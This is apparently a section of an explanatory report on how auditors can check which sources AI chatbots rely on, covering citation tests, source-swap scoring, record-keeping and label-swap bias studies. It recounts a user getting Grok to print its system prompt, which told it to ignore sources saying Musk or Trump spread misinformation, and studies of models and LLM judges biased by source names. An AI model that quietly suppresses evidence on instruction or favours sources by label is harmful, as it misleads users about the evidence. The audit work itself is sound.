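The test needs a control. In one version, Khan and Bhuyan added the words to a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. All of the original answers cited that passage, and 79% to 90% of the new answers did, so the high rate alone doesn't show that the added words led the model to cite it.

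Given these results, an auditor can't rely on citations alone to establish where a chatbot's answers come from. A chatbot that links only to government pages may still take some of its answers from training, so removing a page from its sources might change the link without changing the answer. An auditor can test this by altering or removing the page and asking again, but that requires control over what the model reads, which outsiders rarely have with a commercial search tool.

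### Published instructions

A model's system prompt can include instructions to ignore certain sources. In February 2025, an X user asked Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, who spread the most disinformation on X. According to eWeek, the user also told it to print its instructions for choosing sources. One of them was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat traced screenshots of the exchange to a user called Wyatt Walls, who posts about AI and law.

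A chatbot can invent instructions when someone asks for them, so a screenshot alone is weak evidence, but xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed this instruction. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". He also called the change "obviously not in line with our values", as The Decoder (2025) reports, and xAI reversed it after users complained.

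The instruction excluded sources because of their conclusions, regardless of quality. It would exclude both a careful investigation and an anonymous rant if they accused Musk of spreading misinformation, but could allow a poor article that defended him. Someone auditing the citations might have noticed that critical articles were missing, but the reason was in the prompt.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* treats this and the February incident as part of a longer dispute over whether xAI was adjusting Grok's answers for political reasons. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

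Two months later, users blamed a new instruction for a shift to the right in Grok's answers, Fortune (2025) reports. The instruction told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. In one answer, Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

An auditor has to test an instruction, not just read it, to learn how much difference it makes. With access to the same model, the auditor can ask it several hundred questions with the instruction and again without it, then compare the sources and the answers.

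Outsiders also need to know that the published prompt is the one in use, and they need dated versions of it, which they lacked when America.gov began refusing questions about the 2020 election. Even a complete prompt leaves out the training data, how the search engine ranks results, and any agreements with publishers.

### The source-swap test

Suppose an evaluator scores two models on 200 claims about dates, places and quantities, first against reference set A and then against set B. Both sets contain an answer for every claim.

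| | Matches with set A | Matches with set B |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 180 (90%) | 150 (75%) |
| Model Y | 170 (85%) | 165 (82.5%) |

Model X leads by 10 claims if the evaluator uses source A, but model Y leads by 15 with source B. An evaluator who published only one of these results could choose which model appeared more truthful.

To find the claims responsible, the evaluator can:

1. Make a table with one row per claim, showing the answers from A, B, X and Y.
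2. Remove the rows in which A and B agree, because they add the same amount to a model's score under either set.
3. Remove the rows in which X and Y give the same answer, because they cannot put one model ahead of the other.
4. Sort the remaining rows by which set each model matches.

Suppose sources A and B agree on 160 of 200 claims. Model X matches them on 146 of the 160 and model Y on 150, so Y is slightly ahead. On the 40 claims where the sources disagree, X matches A 34 times and B 4 times, while Y matches A 20 times and B 15 times. The two models give the same answer on 19 of those 40 claims, which leaves 21 to examine.

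| X matches | Y matches | Claims | Effect on X's lead of replacing A with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 12 | −24 |
| A | Neither | 5 | −5 |
| B | A | 2 | +4 |
| Neither | A | 1 | +1 |
| Neither | B | 1 | −1 |
| **Total** | | **21** | **−25** |

Each of the 12 claims in the first row shifts the gap between X and Y by two, because X loses a match and Y gains one. Together, the 21 claims turn X's lead of 10 into a deficit of 15.

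The evaluator can now read 21 claims instead of 200 and look for the reason for each disagreement. One set may be out of date or contain a mistake, or the two may define a term differently. If most of the 12 claims are about one subject, such as vaccines, the models may be equally good on everything else.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues scored annotators' work on customer-service texts against two references. An evaluator can make the same kind of comparison when an answer key has been corrected, by scoring a model with the old key and then the new one.

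The test cannot detect errors that both sets share, so some of the 160 agreed answers could be wrong. An auditor could also try many alternative sets and publish only the one that reverses the ranking. Naming the second set before scoring any answers would prevent this.

If set B covers fewer claims than set A, the evaluator should compare the models only on the claims that both sets cover. Otherwise, a change in score could come from the change in subjects.

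### Records of how someone chose the sources

Auditors using the first three methods examine a system from outside. A designating body can make their work much easier by keeping a record of its decisions.

| Record | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Rules for including a source | Whether the body applied them to every source |
| Dated versions of the list | Which sources counted on the day of a test |
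| Reasons for each change | Whether similar sources received similar treatment |
| Payments and other conflicts of interest | Whether the body benefits from a choice |
| Appeals and their outcomes | Whether critics can get an error corrected |
| Disagreements among the people choosing | How many decisions could easily have gone the other way |

Carragher's list of news outlets illustrates several of these. It began with 25,631 web domains. Published rules removed those with no country code, no measurable traffic or a category unrelated to news, and then those with no recorded owner, which left 9,761. People checked a sample of 200 of these and judged that 75% were news sites, or 89% if magazines and sports outlets count.

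The list takes its ownership information from Wikipedia and its database, Wikidata. For 638 American outlets, Carragher compared the list with a separate directory, and the two named the same owner 73.5% of the time. Where they differed, the directory was usually right, because Wikipedia still listed the owner from before a recent sale. Agreement rose to 93.6% when a match with the previous owner also counted. Readers can therefore see how often the list is wrong and what usually causes the errors. The check covers only the United States, where Wikipedia's coverage is better than in many other countries.

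A body that chooses sources can measure disagreement among its staff by having two people apply its rules separately. Suppose they each review the same 100 outlets. Both accept 60, both reject 20, and each accepts ten that the other rejects. They agree on 80% of the outlets, which gives a kappa of 0.52 after correcting for chance agreement. If the body publishes only its final list, readers can't see that the reviewers disagreed on 20 outlets.

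#### Conflicts of interest

An auditor can have a conflict of interest too. In September 2026, NewsGuard published an audit of seven chatbots' answers about American elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 81 of the 168 answers (48.2%) cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

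NewsGuard sells reliability ratings, so it may benefit when an audit shows that chatbots fail to label partisan sites, but this does not make the count wrong. If the company releases the 168 answers and its list of partisan sites, another team can repeat the count and dispute which sites belong on the list.

AI companies also have financial ties to some sources. IPPR (2026) found that they pay for content from some outlets, which their tools prioritise, while using other publishers' content for free. A published list of these agreements would let an auditor compare how often a system cites outlets that have them and outlets that don't. Agreements do not guarantee accurate citations, since the Tow Center found that chatbots also misidentified articles from publishers that had signed them.

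#### Appeals

Wikipedia's public discussions are one example of a record of appeals. A private company could publish a shorter record that lists how many complaints it received, how many led to a change, and how long each decision took.

Good records do not guarantee good choices. A body could follow its published rules exactly and still exclude the best source on a subject. It could also make a decision on other grounds and write down a justification afterwards, though this is harder if it has to publish its rules before applying them.

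### Changing the label on a text

A model may treat sources unequally even when they are all on an approved list. To test this, researchers show a model the same text attributed to different sources. If its judgment of the text changes, the source's name must be the cause, because nothing else is different.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with real news articles from AllSides, a site that groups coverage of an event by political leaning. For each of 3,855 events, a model had to choose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The researchers then hid the outlets' names or swapped them.

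Swapping the outlet names on the articles noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Most of the larger models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they chose right-leaning articles more often when these carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Smaller models showed weaker preferences. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference, and sometimes strengthened the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles.

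*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models with invented sources and invented facts, so that the reputations of real outlets would not affect the results. The models received pairs of conflicting statements about fictional people, places and organisations, with one statement attributed, for example, to a made-up government agency and the other to a made-up newspaper. Neither statement was true, so the models could not have learned in training which one was correct.

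Overall, the models gave the most weight to statements from government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But repeating a statement from a lower-ranked source could reverse this order. Someone might therefore be able to influence a model that searches the web by publishing the same claim many times.

An author's stated nationality can also change how a model rates a text. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 short texts on political and social subjects. All four gave lower scores when the author was described as "a person from China", and the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner showed the largest drop. It gave one text in favour of Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China".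 Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should be expected to support China's position on Taiwan.

Models that grade other models' work have a similar weakness. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told Gemini 3.1 Pro that it had selected a set of story ideas, when another model had selected them, and then had it rate the selection. A benchmark that uses a model as its judge can reduce the risk of bias by not telling the judge who wrote each answer.

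#### Do these preferences affect real searches?

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers. They worked out which websites each model preferred, then looked at pairs of results where one result met one more of the user's requirements than the other.

The median model chose the worse of two results 68% of the time when that result came from a site it preferred and the better one came from a site it tended to avoid. When the sites were swapped, it chose the worse result 2% of the time. These figures count only cases where the model chose exactly one result. Putting a preferred site's name on the same result also made the models choose it more often, so the quality of the sites' pages cannot fully explain the preference.

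The experiment covered shopping, travel and papers rather than disputed facts, but it suggests that a model with 100 approved sources may rely on the same few.

#### When a preference is reasonable

A preference for certain sources can be reasonable. In another experiment by Khan and colleagues, models chose papers labeled with the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s name 96% of the time on health, but only 19% on computer vision. A sensible reader might also favor the journal more on health. Changing the labels can measure how much a name affects a model's choices, but can't determine how much influence is justified.

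The method can also create unlikely combinations, such as a conservative editorial attributed to a left-wing magazine. The mismatch, as well as the name, may then affect the model's response. Invented sources avoid this problem, but an auditor learns less from them about real outlets.

### Does an audit need its own reference facts?

One objection to such audits is that auditors also have to decide what is true. If they check a reference set against facts they chose themselves, their choice will need auditing too.

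The objection applies to some checks and not to others.

| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does the link work, and does the page contain the quotation? | The page |
| Have the instructions or the list of sources changed? | Dated copies |
| Does the model refuse a question it used to answer? | The same question, asked repeatedly |
| Does a judgment depend on the source's name? | The same text under two names |
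| Does a ranking depend on the reference set? | Two reference sets, neither of which has to be right |
| Does the source support the answer? | The source, and a rule for doubtful cases |
| Are the cited outlets reliable or politically balanced? | Somebody's ratings of outlets |
| Is the reference set accurate? | Evidence from outside the set |

The objection does not apply to the first five checks. The Grok instruction, for example, was a problem whether or not Musk had spread misinformation, because it removed the evidence on one side of the question. People who disagree about whether he had could still agree on the instruction's wording.

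An auditor can check whether a source supports an answer without knowing whether the source is right, but two careful readers may still disagree about what the source implies.

The last two checks still depend on outside sources. Yang and Aral and colleagues had to use other people's ratings of outlets, and any errors in those ratings affect their conclusions. A source-swap test can identify the 21 claims that reverse a ranking, but someone has to look outside both sets to learn which answers are correct.

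Auditors can make their work easier to check by starting with claims that original records can settle, such as a vote count, a court judgment or a birth certificate. They can publish the record beside each claim, so a critic can dispute one item without rejecting the whole audit. Two groups that distrust each other could also agree on the records before either sees the model's scores.

For claims about causes, definitions or the future, an auditor can report the answers in each reference set and how the models' scores change depending on which set is used. The auditor can leave the question of which set is right to people who can argue about the evidence.
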